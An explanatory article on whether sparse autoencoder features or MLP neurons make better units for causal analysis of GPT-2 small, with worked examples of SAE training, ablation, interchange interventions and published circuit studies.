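# Sparse autoencoder features as basic units for causal analysis of GPT-2 small

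## GPT-2 small, its hidden states and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output, in terms of its internal quantities. Its explanations are causal claims that if some internal part had taken a different value, the output would have changed in a particular way. Neurons, the individual numbers that a language model computes as it processes text, are the obvious parts to use in these explanations, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Since 2023 many researchers have preferred the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a short list of active entries from a large learned dictionary. In a third, supervised approach, the researcher names a concept in advance and trains a procedure to find the direction inside the model that represents it.

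Much of the evidence on this choice comes from one language model, GPT-2 small, and a handful of publicly available SAEs for it.

### The model

GPT-2 small is the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters, though older texts give 117 million because OpenAI at first miscounted, according to its notice on GitHub. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of 50,257. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model card, OpenAI trained it on WebText, 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and never published the dataset. Researchers who need similar text use OpenWebText, a public imitation.

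Inside the model, each token becomes a vector of 768 numbers, which passes through 12 layers. A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information from one token's vector to another's, and the feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

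*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called this running sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through linear maps, and the stream does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. A token's hidden state at a layer is the value of the stream at that point.

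The word "neuron" has two meanings in this literature. An MLP neuron is a unit inside a feed-forward block, measured after the block's nonlinear function. GPT-2 small has 3,072 of these per layer, four times the width of the residual stream. A residual-stream neuron is one of the 768 coordinates of the hidden state. The nonlinear function acts on each MLP neuron separately, so there is some reason to treat each one as a real unit of the computation. The case is much weaker for a residual-stream coordinate because, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that touches it, and get a model with identical behaviour and different coordinates.

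In practice, residual-stream coordinates are not quite arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, confirmed that individual coordinates stand out in trained transformers. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, compared SAE features with "neurons" as units for intervening on what the model knows about cities. Their "neurons" were residual-stream coordinates, so the result is only indirect evidence about MLP neurons.

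Researchers still use GPT-2 small, despite its size and age, partly because so many people have already studied it. In 2023, Wang and colleagues worked out how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". They traced the behaviour to a set of attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) that detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the other name to the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) could therefore check SAE features against a known mechanism in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. Few larger models allow such a check. GPT-2 small is also cheap to study. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Joseph Bloom (2024) reported training an SAE for it in about three hours, and put the cost of an earlier twenty-hour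 run at roughly $10. The model remains in use, and Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page, part of a public catalogue of model features, lists two new releases for it in November 2026.

The drawback of GPT-2 small is its limited factual knowledge. Chaudhary and Geiger had to put five worked examples in the prompt to get it to name a city's country reliably.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes a hidden state x, turns it into a list of feature activations f, and then tries to rebuild x from that list. The standard version has an encoder and a decoder:

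f = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b

The encoder first subtracts b, a learned vector near a typical hidden state, from the hidden state x, so that the features describe how this token departs from the typical one. Each row of the matrix W_e is one feature's encoder direction, and multiplying by W_e measures how far x − b points along each direction. The encoder then adds a bias for each feature, which acts as a threshold when it is negative, and the ReLU function sets every negative result to zero. The output is the list of activations, most of which are zero.

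The decoder reconstructs the hidden state from the feature activations. Each column of W_d is one feature's decoder direction, a vector with as many entries as the hidden state. The decoder multiplies each decoder direction by that feature's activation, sums the results and adds b back. A feature's decoder direction determines what it contributes to the hidden state, and can differ from the encoder direction, which determines when the feature is on.

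Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, averaged over millions of tokens:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The squared error term penalises inaccurate reconstruction of the hidden state. On its own, it would not produce interpretable features, because a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries can reconstruct a 768-number vector in infinitely many ways. The second term, the L1 penalty, increases with the total activation and so favours solutions in which few features are active. The superposition hypothesis, that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, gives a reason to expect such solutions to exist. The constant λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity.

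The trainer fixes every decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving all the activations and doubling the length of every decoder direction.

Researchers want to control L0, the average number of features active on a token. They penalise the sum of the activations instead, because a count does not change smoothly and so provides no useful gradient for training. This substitution has a side effect, as a small example shows.

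Suppose that the hidden state has two entries instead of 768, with x = (4, 5) and b = (1, 1), so that x − b = (3, 4). The SAE has three features:

| Feature | Encoder direction | Encoder bias | Before ReLU | Activation | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | −2 | 3 − 4 − 2 = −3 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| B | (−1, 1) | −2 | −3 + 4 − 2 = −1 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.5 | 1.8 + 3.2 − 0.5 = 4.5 | 4.5 | (0.6, 0.8) |

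Only feature C is active for this token. The decoder returns 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) + (1, 1) = (3.7, 4.6). The reconstruction error, the part of x that the SAE leaves out, is (0.3, 0.4), and its squared length is 0.25. With λ = 1, the loss is 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75.

Setting A to 3 and B to 4 would rebuild x perfectly, but the penalty would be 7, so using the single feature C gives a lower loss than using the pair, as intended. Setting C to 5 would also rebuild x perfectly, but the loss would be 5, which is still higher than 4.75. The SAE therefore gets a lower loss by setting C below its true strength. This is called shrinkage, and it also occurs in real SAEs. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) held the decoders of trained SAEs fixed and searched for the activations that best rebuilt the hidden states. In standard SAEs, these activations were on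 average higher than the ones the encoder gave.

Their remedy was the top-k SAE. Its encoder computes the same scores, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

f = TopK(W_e(x − b))

The loss is then the squared error alone. L0 equals k by construction, so there is no λ to tune, and no penalty shrinks the remaining activations. With k = 1 in the example above, training could raise C to 5. Gao and colleagues found that top-k SAEs reconstructed hidden states better than standard ones with the same number of active features, and that the gap widened as the dictionaries grew.

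A drawback of a fixed k is that every token gets the same number of features, however much or little there is to describe. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead fixed only the average number over a batch of tokens. At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with an average of 32 active features, this gave a lower reconstruction error than ordinary top-k. Very few features activated on the marker that opens a text, which carries little information.

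Low reconstruction error and low L0 cannot show that an SAE has found the model's real units. Gao and colleagues noted that a dictionary of unlimited size could reconstruct every hidden state perfectly with one active feature per token, by giving each possible state its own entry, and still have no interesting structure.

### The public SAEs for GPT-2 small

Most of the work on this model uses two sets of SAEs. Bloom released the first in February 2024, with one standard SAE for the residual stream at each of the 12 layers. OpenAI released the second, a top-k set, in June 2024 alongside the research by Gao and colleagues. Its code repository has SAEs for five places in each layer: the MLP neurons, the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, and the residual stream after each block. The details below come from Bloom's account and the configurations on Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* and *0-RES_POST_128K-OAI*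 pages.

| | Bloom's set | OpenAI's residual-stream set |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Standard (ReLU, L1 penalty) | Top-k |
| Features per SAE | 24,576 (32 × 768) | 131,072, with a smaller version of about 32,000 |
| Layers | All 12 | All 12 |
| Where it reads the stream | Before the layer | After the layer |
| Active features per token | 12 to 71 on average, depending on layer | Fixed at k |
| Text | 300 million tokens of OpenWebText | OpenWebText, as Neuronpedia lists it |
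| Length of passages | 128 tokens | 64 tokens |

Bloom's SAEs read the stream before a layer and OpenAI's read it after, so Bloom's SAE for layer 6 and OpenAI's for layer 5 describe the same vectors. Bloom's SAE for layer 0 reads the stream before any layer has changed it, when it holds little beyond the token's identity and position. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of Bloom's whole set for features that fire on a single word and its variants. Of the features found, 91% were in layer 0, probably because of what the stream holds at that point.

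To test how well these SAEs reconstruct hidden states, Bloom ran GPT-2 small with the SAE's output in place of the true hidden state and measured the model's prediction loss, which is normally about 3.3. The loss rose to 3.32 at the first layer and 3.57 at the last. At the last layer, the geometric average of the probability the model gave the correct next token was roughly a quarter lower than usual. About a fifth of the features in the first three layers were dead, meaning they never fired. OpenAI's largest SAE has more than five times as many features per layer as Bloom's. The 2024 version of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* examines one of that size, with k = 32, in its appendices.

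Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, added a smaller set in May 2024. These are end-to-end SAEs, whose training also takes account of the model's final output.

### Ablation and interchange intervention

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the text on which it fires. If all of that text mentions presidents, they call it the president feature. The label is based on a correlation, so to find out whether the feature affects what the model does, they have to change the feature and run the rest of the model.

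The simplest change is ablation, which removes a unit's contribution. Cho and colleagues zero-ablated an SAE feature with activation fᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ by replacing the hidden state x with x − fᵢdᵢ, then compared the model's output before and after. Mean ablation instead sets the unit to its average value over many inputs, because zero may be a value that the rest of the model never normally receives. Both methods test whether the unit is necessary, meaning whether the output gets worse without its information.

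How widely an ablation's effect spreads depends heavily on the unit removed. At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues ablated SAE features one at a time and measured how widely the effect spread over the model's scores for possible next tokens, up to 16 positions ahead. Removing one feature affected the equivalent of 10 to 14% of the scores, while removing one residual-stream coordinate affected 60%, about the same as removing a random direction. A narrow effect is easier to explain than a diffuse one, but it may not be the effect that the feature's label suggests.

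An interchange intervention asks for more. It takes two prompts, a base and a source, and a set of units F that supposedly carries some concept. Chaudhary and Geiger illustrate it with cities. Run the model on a source prompt about Tokyo and record the values of F. Then run it on a base prompt that asks for the country of Paris, but overwrite F with the recorded values. If F carries the country, the model should now answer "Japan". In symbols, for a model M with base b and source s (b here is a prompt, not the SAE's bias vector):

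f = get(M, s, F)

ŷ = M_{F←f}(b)

Ablation can show that a change disrupts the model's behavior, while an interchange intervention tests for a specific new answer, using values the model itself produced on a real input. It can also show that a set of units F encodes more than the intended attribute. If the same swap that changes the model's answer about Paris's country also makes it answer "Asia" when the prompt asks for the continent, then F encodes more than the country.

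A feature can track a concept perfectly and fail both tests. In the earlier SAE with three features, suppose that C fires on every mention of a French city and on nothing else, and that all later layers read the hidden state along one direction, (0.8, −0.6). Changing C by any amount a adds a × (0.6, 0.8) to the hidden state, which changes what the later layers receive by a × (0.48 − 0.48) = 0. Ablating C, or replacing its value with the one from a prompt about Tokyo, therefore leaves the output unchanged. Changing A by the same amount would change what the later layers receive by 0.8a. SAE training does not distinguish the two cases, because the loss depends on how well the SAE rebuilds the hidden state, not on whether later layers use the features. Since information stays in the residual stream until some layer removes it, features like C are to be expected.

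Real features are seldom that inert, but the link between firing and effect varies a great deal. Cho and colleagues studied features whose firing correlates very closely with a single word. Across six models, deleting a feature for a number or digit changed the model's score for that token by more than 0.1 in 58% of cases, compared with 13% for features tied to ordinary nouns. Sometimes other features compensated for the deletion. In Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model, about 98% of deletions left the word ranked within twice its former position when the researchers read a prediction directly from the same layer. In GPT-2 small, the figure was 27% at the one layer they tested, so the deleted features there were much harder to replace. These tests measure the model's score for the same word coming next, and a noun seldom follows itself, so a feature with little effect on that score could still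 matter to some other prediction.

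## The case for sparse autoencoder features as the basic units

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The case for SAE features starts from the fact that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give two examples in *Towards Monosemanticity*. A neuron in Inception v1, an image classifier, fires on the faces of cats and on the fronts of cars. An MLP neuron in a small language model that they trained at Anthropic fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Setting this neuron to zero to study how the model processes Korean would also disturb how it processes the other three kinds of text.

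The usual explanation is superposition. If a model stores concepts as overlapping directions, each involving a mixture of neurons, then each neuron helps represent many concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an earlier Anthropic paper, showed that training can produce this arrangement in very small networks. In one experiment, a network had to pass five concepts through two dimensions. It kept only the two most important when the concepts were often present, but stored more than two, with some interference between them, when each was usually absent.

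Rarity matters because a later layer can detect the wrong concept when two are on together, and the network can tolerate such errors only if this seldom happens. For example, five directions of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle, are 72 degrees apart. Each direction represents a concept, and the concept's reading is how far the hidden state points along that direction. If only concept 1 is on, with strength 1, its reading is 1, its two neighbours have readings of 0.31, and the other two have readings of −0.81. A ReLU with a threshold of 0.31 removes all four false readings. If concepts 1 and 3 are both on with strength 1, each has a reading of only 0.19, while concept 2, which lies between them and is off, has a reading of 0.62, so a later layer would detect concept 2 instead of concepts 1 and 3.

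Anthropic first tried to avoid the problem by training models whose neurons each had a single meaning. Bricken and colleagues reported that even when they let only one neuron fire at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose a model has one neuron that either fires or does not, and there are four equally common contexts, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires in one context, the model gets that token right and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, so polysemanticity alone does not prove superposition. Because of this result, Anthropic stopped trying to change the model and instead decomposed an ordinary one after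 training.

### The first results on language models

Two groups published SAE results on language models within a few weeks of each other in autumn 2023. An interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had already explored the method, and one of the two groups built directly on it.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To score thousands of features without reading them all, they used GPT-4 to describe a feature from text on which it fired, then used GPT-3.5 to predict from that description how strongly the feature would fire on other text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

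SAE features scored higher on average than residual-stream coordinates, random directions, and PCA and ICA components. The coordinates did no better than random directions. But the SAE features' lead shrank with depth and almost disappeared in the last layer, and many individual scores were modest. For example, the first five features in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer. Their dictionaries had 512 to 131,072 features, and they concentrated on one with 4,096. Their best-known example is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. No single neuron was nearly as specific to Arabic script. They found only one neuron with any Arabic script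 among its 20 strongest examples, and only one of those 20 was Arabic.

They also deleted the feature, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, the model continued in Arabic script instead of counting.

"Towards Monosemanticity" claimed that features offer "a more monosemantic unit of analysis than the model's neurons themselves". It took no position on whether a model is really made of features or they are only a handy way to describe it.

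### From interpretable features to causal units

Using features as the units of causal explanation takes a longer argument, which one can set out like this:

1. Models represent concepts as directions in the hidden state.
2. Only a few concepts are active on any one token.
3. An SAE finds the directions that the model uses.
4. Later layers read those same directions.
5. So changing one SAE feature changes one concept, and the output changes to match.

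There is a good deal of evidence that concepts are directions. Bricken and colleagues pointed to the old finding that adding and subtracting word vectors can solve analogies, and to neurons with a single clear meaning, since a neuron is itself a direction. A network that Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello at first seemed not to store the state of the board as directions, but Neel Nanda found the directions by describing each piece as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than as black or white. Some exceptions remain, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites several papers on interpretable features with a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

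The assumption that few concepts are active at once rests largely on plausibility. Most text contains no Arabic script, DNA sequences or legal citations. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that they knew little about which features language models contain, and argued from the examples they had, which were similarly rare.

It is harder to check whether SAEs find the right directions. Cunningham and colleagues could cite experiments on artificial data, in which a sparsity penalty recovers directions the researcher already knows, but nobody knows the true directions in a real language model. As a substitute, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* measured how well the best single feature predicted the answer in each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, covering subjects such as sentiment and the language of a text. In GPT-2 small, the best SAE feature did much better than the best residual-stream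 coordinate. The comparison slightly favors SAEs, because a dictionary of many thousands of features offers more chances of a match than 768 coordinates do. It also assumes, as the paper concedes, that those 61 concepts are natural ones for the model.

When Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, accuracy changed smoothly and no setting stood out as the right one. They took this as some evidence against a single correct dictionary. Later researchers have asked whether a second training run finds the same features.

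SAE training provides no evidence for the fourth premise, that later layers read these directions, because it does not take later layers into account. Bricken and colleagues therefore treated a feature's effect on the output as an independent check. This check was easy in their one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the output is close to linear, but in GPT-2 small the effect may have to pass through up to 12 layers.

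Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion needs something more, as an example with numbers shows. Suppose that a hidden state has two entries and two active features, and that the bias b is zero:

| | Activation | Decoder direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "French" | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| "Capital city" | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 4) |
| Reconstruction error | | | (0.1, −0.2) |
| Hidden state x | | | (5.1, 3.8) |

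Deleting "French" replaces x with x − fᵢdᵢ = (5.1, 3.8) − 2 × (1, 0) = (3.1, 3.8). This leaves exactly the "capital city" contribution plus the reconstruction error, so only one feature has changed in terms of the SAE.

Later layers, however, receive only the sum. Suppose that a later unit detects capital cities by measuring the hidden state along (0.6, 0.8). The edit lowers its reading from 5.1 × 0.6 + 3.8 × 0.8 = 6.1 to 3.1 × 0.6 + 3.8 × 0.8 = 4.9. Deleting "French" has weakened "capital city" by 1.2, because the two directions overlap. A unit that reads along (0, 1) instead gets 3.8 both before and after the edit. Whether the edit changes one concept or two therefore depends on how later layers read the hidden state. Superposition predicts overlapping directions, so the hypothesis that motivates SAEs also gives a reason to expect side effects. The model may suppress small ones with thresholds,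 as in the example of the circle, but we would have to test whether it does.

Evidence about when a feature fires cannot replace this test. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved a general result of this kind. Ordinary prompts show only how the output varies across the hidden states they produce. An edit can push the hidden state in a direction in which it never varies on those prompts, so two models could agree on every ordinary prompt and still respond differently to the edit. In the paper's simplest example, two features always fire together but the model uses only the second, so the first correlates perfectly with the output even though changing it has no effect on the output.

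They then measured the problem in four models, including GPT-2 with one of Bloom's SAEs, by testing predictions of whether deleting a feature would raise or lower the model's score for the correct answer. A linear predictor fitted to ordinary activity got the direction right in 21% of cases in GPT-2. A prediction from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the hidden state, was right in 92%. The 21% looks worse than guessing partly because the linear predictor saw only the last token and often predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as a miss. They advised using activity to find candidate features and basing causal claims on evidence about the specific intervention.

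Some features pass a causal test. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculated which output tokens each feature's decoder direction promotes, using the model's weights and ignoring when the feature fires. In two of Google's Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". The exact share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose.

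They deleted samples of these features in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on the prompt where it fired most strongly. For each one, they also deleted a comparison feature of matched size that fired at the same position but had no coherent group. The coherent feature had the larger effect on its predicted token in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median effect on the token's score was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the coherent features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the comparison features. So for a sizeable minority of features, a label predicts an effect, at least on the most favourable prompt. The others may have other effects, such as influencing where the next layer's attention goes.

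### Circuits built from features

The most influential causal evidence for SAE features comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024). A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for some behaviour. Earlier researchers had mostly built circuits from large components such as attention heads. Marks and colleagues built them from SAE features in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with circuits built from neurons.

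Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The teacher", the model should prefer "is", and after "The teachers" it should prefer "are". Let m be the difference between the log probabilities of the two verbs. The importance of a feature a is how much an interchange intervention on it changes m:

effect of a = m(sentence 1, with a from sentence 2) − m(sentence 1)

Running the model once per feature would take too long, so they estimated the effect with gradients:

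effect of a ≈ (gradient of m with respect to a) × (a in sentence 2 − a in sentence 1)

In practice they averaged the gradient over ten steps between the two values, which was more accurate in the early layers. They kept every feature whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold. They also treated the reconstruction error at each place in the model as a separate unit, so that the features and errors added up to the true hidden state.

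To score a circuit C, they set everything outside it to its average value and measured how much of the behaviour survived:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every unit averaged out. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

In Pythia-70M, a feature circuit of about 100 units explained most of the behaviour, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half of it. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were about 500 and 50,000. Removing a few units from the feature circuit destroyed the models' performance, while the same effect required removing hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

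These ratios overstate the advantage of features. An error unit is a whole vector, which can carry as much information as many neurons, and Marks and colleagues said that error units and neurons are not fairly comparable. When they removed the error units from the residual stream, the feature circuits could no longer come close to full performance. The comparison also favors features because they counted any coordinate of a vector as a neuron, including coordinates of the residual stream, which are weaker candidates than MLP neurons. Researchers reopened the comparison with neurons in 2026.

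The circuits that people could read also explained much less. For sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees has", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until a person could label every feature. This left 86 units in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, each with a faithfulness of 0.21. The mechanism still made sense. Some features detected whether the main noun was singular or plural, some detected where the relative clause began and ended, and others promoted the matching verb form.

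Their second experiment used features to edit a model. They trained a classifier on top of each model to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by relying on gender, and largely did. Marks and colleagues found the features that contributed to its decisions, examined what each one responded to, and deleted those that seemed irrelevant to profession. In Pythia this meant deleting 55 of 67 features. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in both professions. For gender, the ideal accuracy is 50%, because the classifier's answers then carry no information about gender.

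| Pythia-70M | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Random features deleted | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons averaged out | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features deleted | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features deleted, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

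Marks and colleagues gave the neurons an unfair advantage by using the balanced data to pick the ones most responsible for the gender bias, while they picked the features by reading alone. The neurons still did worse, because those that encoded gender also encoded profession.

This is good evidence that a person can understand features well enough to choose which ones to remove. It is weaker evidence that one feature corresponds to one concept, since removing gender took 55 features, most of the circuit. A rival method worked without features. It trained a classifier only on how closely each text matched a set of named concepts, and reached 83.3% accuracy on profession in Pythia. In Gemma it reached 90.2%, compared with 76.0% for deleting features without retraining and 95.0% for deleting them and retraining.

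### Attention features and the IOI task

GPT-2 small allows a sharper test, because Wang and colleagues had already explained most of how it handles the sentence about Mary and John, an example of the indirect object identification (IOI) task. At the second "John", certain attention heads in layers 5 and 6 pass on a signal about where the name first appeared, and later heads use it to turn attention away from John. The one gap in their explanation was that nobody knew what this signal encoded.

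In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the outputs of the attention heads in each layer. These SAEs averaged 3 to 21 active features per token. The researchers inspected 30 live features in each layer and judged about 80% of them interpretable. Many other features were dead, meaning they never fired. In an interim report, *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (2024), the same team found that 5% of features were dead in the best layer and 84% in the last.

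For the IOI task, they rewrote the layer 5 attention output as SAE features plus the reconstruction error, then deleted the features one at a time. Three deletions clearly reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". All three features fired on repeated names, but they differed in whether the name had first appeared before or after the word "and". This suggested that the signal encodes which side of "and" the name was on, rather than the name's position in the sentence.

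They then tested this idea without SAEs. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from altered prompts. One set of prompts had different names and extra text at the start and in the middle, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". With these outputs, the model retained 93% of its preference for the right name, on a scale where deleting the outputs counts as 0%. The other set changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model retained 43%.

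This is perhaps the most convincing result in favour of SAE features, because researchers used them to find a new fact about a mechanism that people had already studied closely. The decisive experiment confirmed the hypothesis drawn from the features, but it swapped whole attention outputs. It did not test whether swapping a single feature would change which side of "and" the model places a name on.

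The same pattern appears in their work on two induction heads in layer 5. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and attends to what came next. The SAE features suggested that one head specialises in longer repeated passages. To check, Kissane and colleagues took real examples of long repetition and shortened the match to one token. That head's attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head's stayed at 0.43.

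### Tracing features through GPT-2 small

In *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, a forum post that used Bloom's SAEs, David Udell tried to follow features from layer to layer. For a fixed prompt, Udell deleted the features at one layer one at a time, recorded how the features at the next layer changed, and drew the largest effects as arrows in a graph. On the prompt "Copyright (C", where the model gives a closing parenthesis a probability of 82.3%, this produced four chains of features. One seemed to concern text in parentheses, two concerned words that begin with C, and one concerned acronyms.

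Udell checked each chain by deleting it on a new prompt and, for comparison, deleting an arbitrary chain with the same number of features at the same layers.

| Chain | Token it should support | Original probability | Drop after deleting the chain | Drop after deleting the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheses | ")" | 42.2% | 42.2 points | 3.0 points |
| Acronyms | "DI", after "Foreign Direct Investment (F" | 99.9% | 80.7 points | 1.5 points |
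| C-words, first chain | "NET", after "C" | 14.9% | 14.9 points | 14.8 points |

The first two results are striking. The third shows why a comparison is necessary, since the arbitrary chain did almost the same damage to "NET". In a more demanding test, Udell deleted every feature except those in the chains, and the model's output became meaningless. The chains are therefore necessary for some predictions but far from sufficient.

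Udell later became more doubtful. Udell and collaborators applied the gradient method of Marks and colleagues to GPT-2 small and reported a negative result. They took five prompts, including "Make America Great", and looked at the feature that contributed most to each prediction. That feature promoted the model's top-ranked token in only two cases. Even in those cases, tracing back did not help, because two of the three strongest inputs had no clear meaning and the third was a feature for casual exclamations.

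Deleting a chain with a clear meaning still had sensible effects, but they could not find out why the model had activated it. They concluded that separate SAEs, each approximating the model at one point, do not link up into full explanations, but thought dictionaries spanning many layers might.

### Which features steer behaviour

Anthropic has moved to such dictionaries with its cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but have features that read from one layer and write to several later ones. Even so, similar-looking features can have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that fire on the word "green" when someone asks a model for the colour of grass. Both fire on similar text and directly promote only tokens related to green, but suppressing one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

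The researchers traced the difference to the later features each one connects to. The feature that did not affect the answer feeds into features for colour codes in programming. When they asked for the hexadecimal code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. So it had a causal role, but a narrower one than its label suggested.

To see whether this generalises, they assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to have done so. A perfect ranking would score 0 and guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when given only the text on which each feature fired most strongly, 0.446 when also given the tokens each feature directly promotes, and 0.355 when given each feature's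 later connections as well.

Anthropic presented this as preliminary work, and the test is deliberately hard because the features in each group look alike. But researchers face the same choice whenever several features seem to represent one concept. They usually label features by the text that activates them, and in this test, choosing by that text was barely better than guessing.

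## The case for neurons as the basic units

SAE features come from a second network, so a researcher who explains a model with them also relies on how well that network describes it. Neurons avoid this problem. The model already contains them, and nobody has to train anything to find them. They also leave nothing out of the block they belong to. In GPT-2 small, the output of an MLP block is exactly

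MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₃₀₇₂w₃₀₇₂ + bias

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is its output vector, a list of 768 numbers that is the same for every input. There is no reconstruction error. The activations are also the quantities with which the block actually computes, whereas an SAE can learn a feature that no later layer uses.

However, the sum covers only the MLP block. GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John mostly through its attention heads, so MLP neurons could at best explain a small part of how it does so.

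### Why MLP neurons have a special status

The argument that neurons are the model's own units works for MLP neurons but not for residual-stream coordinates. As Elhage and colleagues pointed out, one could rotate the stream without changing the model's behaviour. If the stream holds Rx wherever it used to hold x, for some rotation R, and WR⁻¹ replaces every matrix W that reads from it, the next layer receives

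(WR⁻¹)(Rx) = Wx

which is what it received before. (GPT-2's normalisation steps depend slightly on the choice of coordinates, but one can first fold that dependence into the neighbouring matrices.) So nothing about the model's behaviour could make the 300th coordinate a more natural unit than any other direction.

The same trick fails inside an MLP block, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons have the values (1, −1) before a ReLU, which turns them into (1, 0). If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees first, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The same thing happens with GELU, the smoother version of ReLU that GPT-2 small uses. Researchers therefore say that MLP neurons form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture singles out these coordinates.

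A privileged basis makes concepts more likely to line up with neurons during training, but does not guarantee it. For example, one MLP neuron in Anthropic's small model fired on Korean text, academic citations and HTTP requests, even though MLP activations have a privileged basis.

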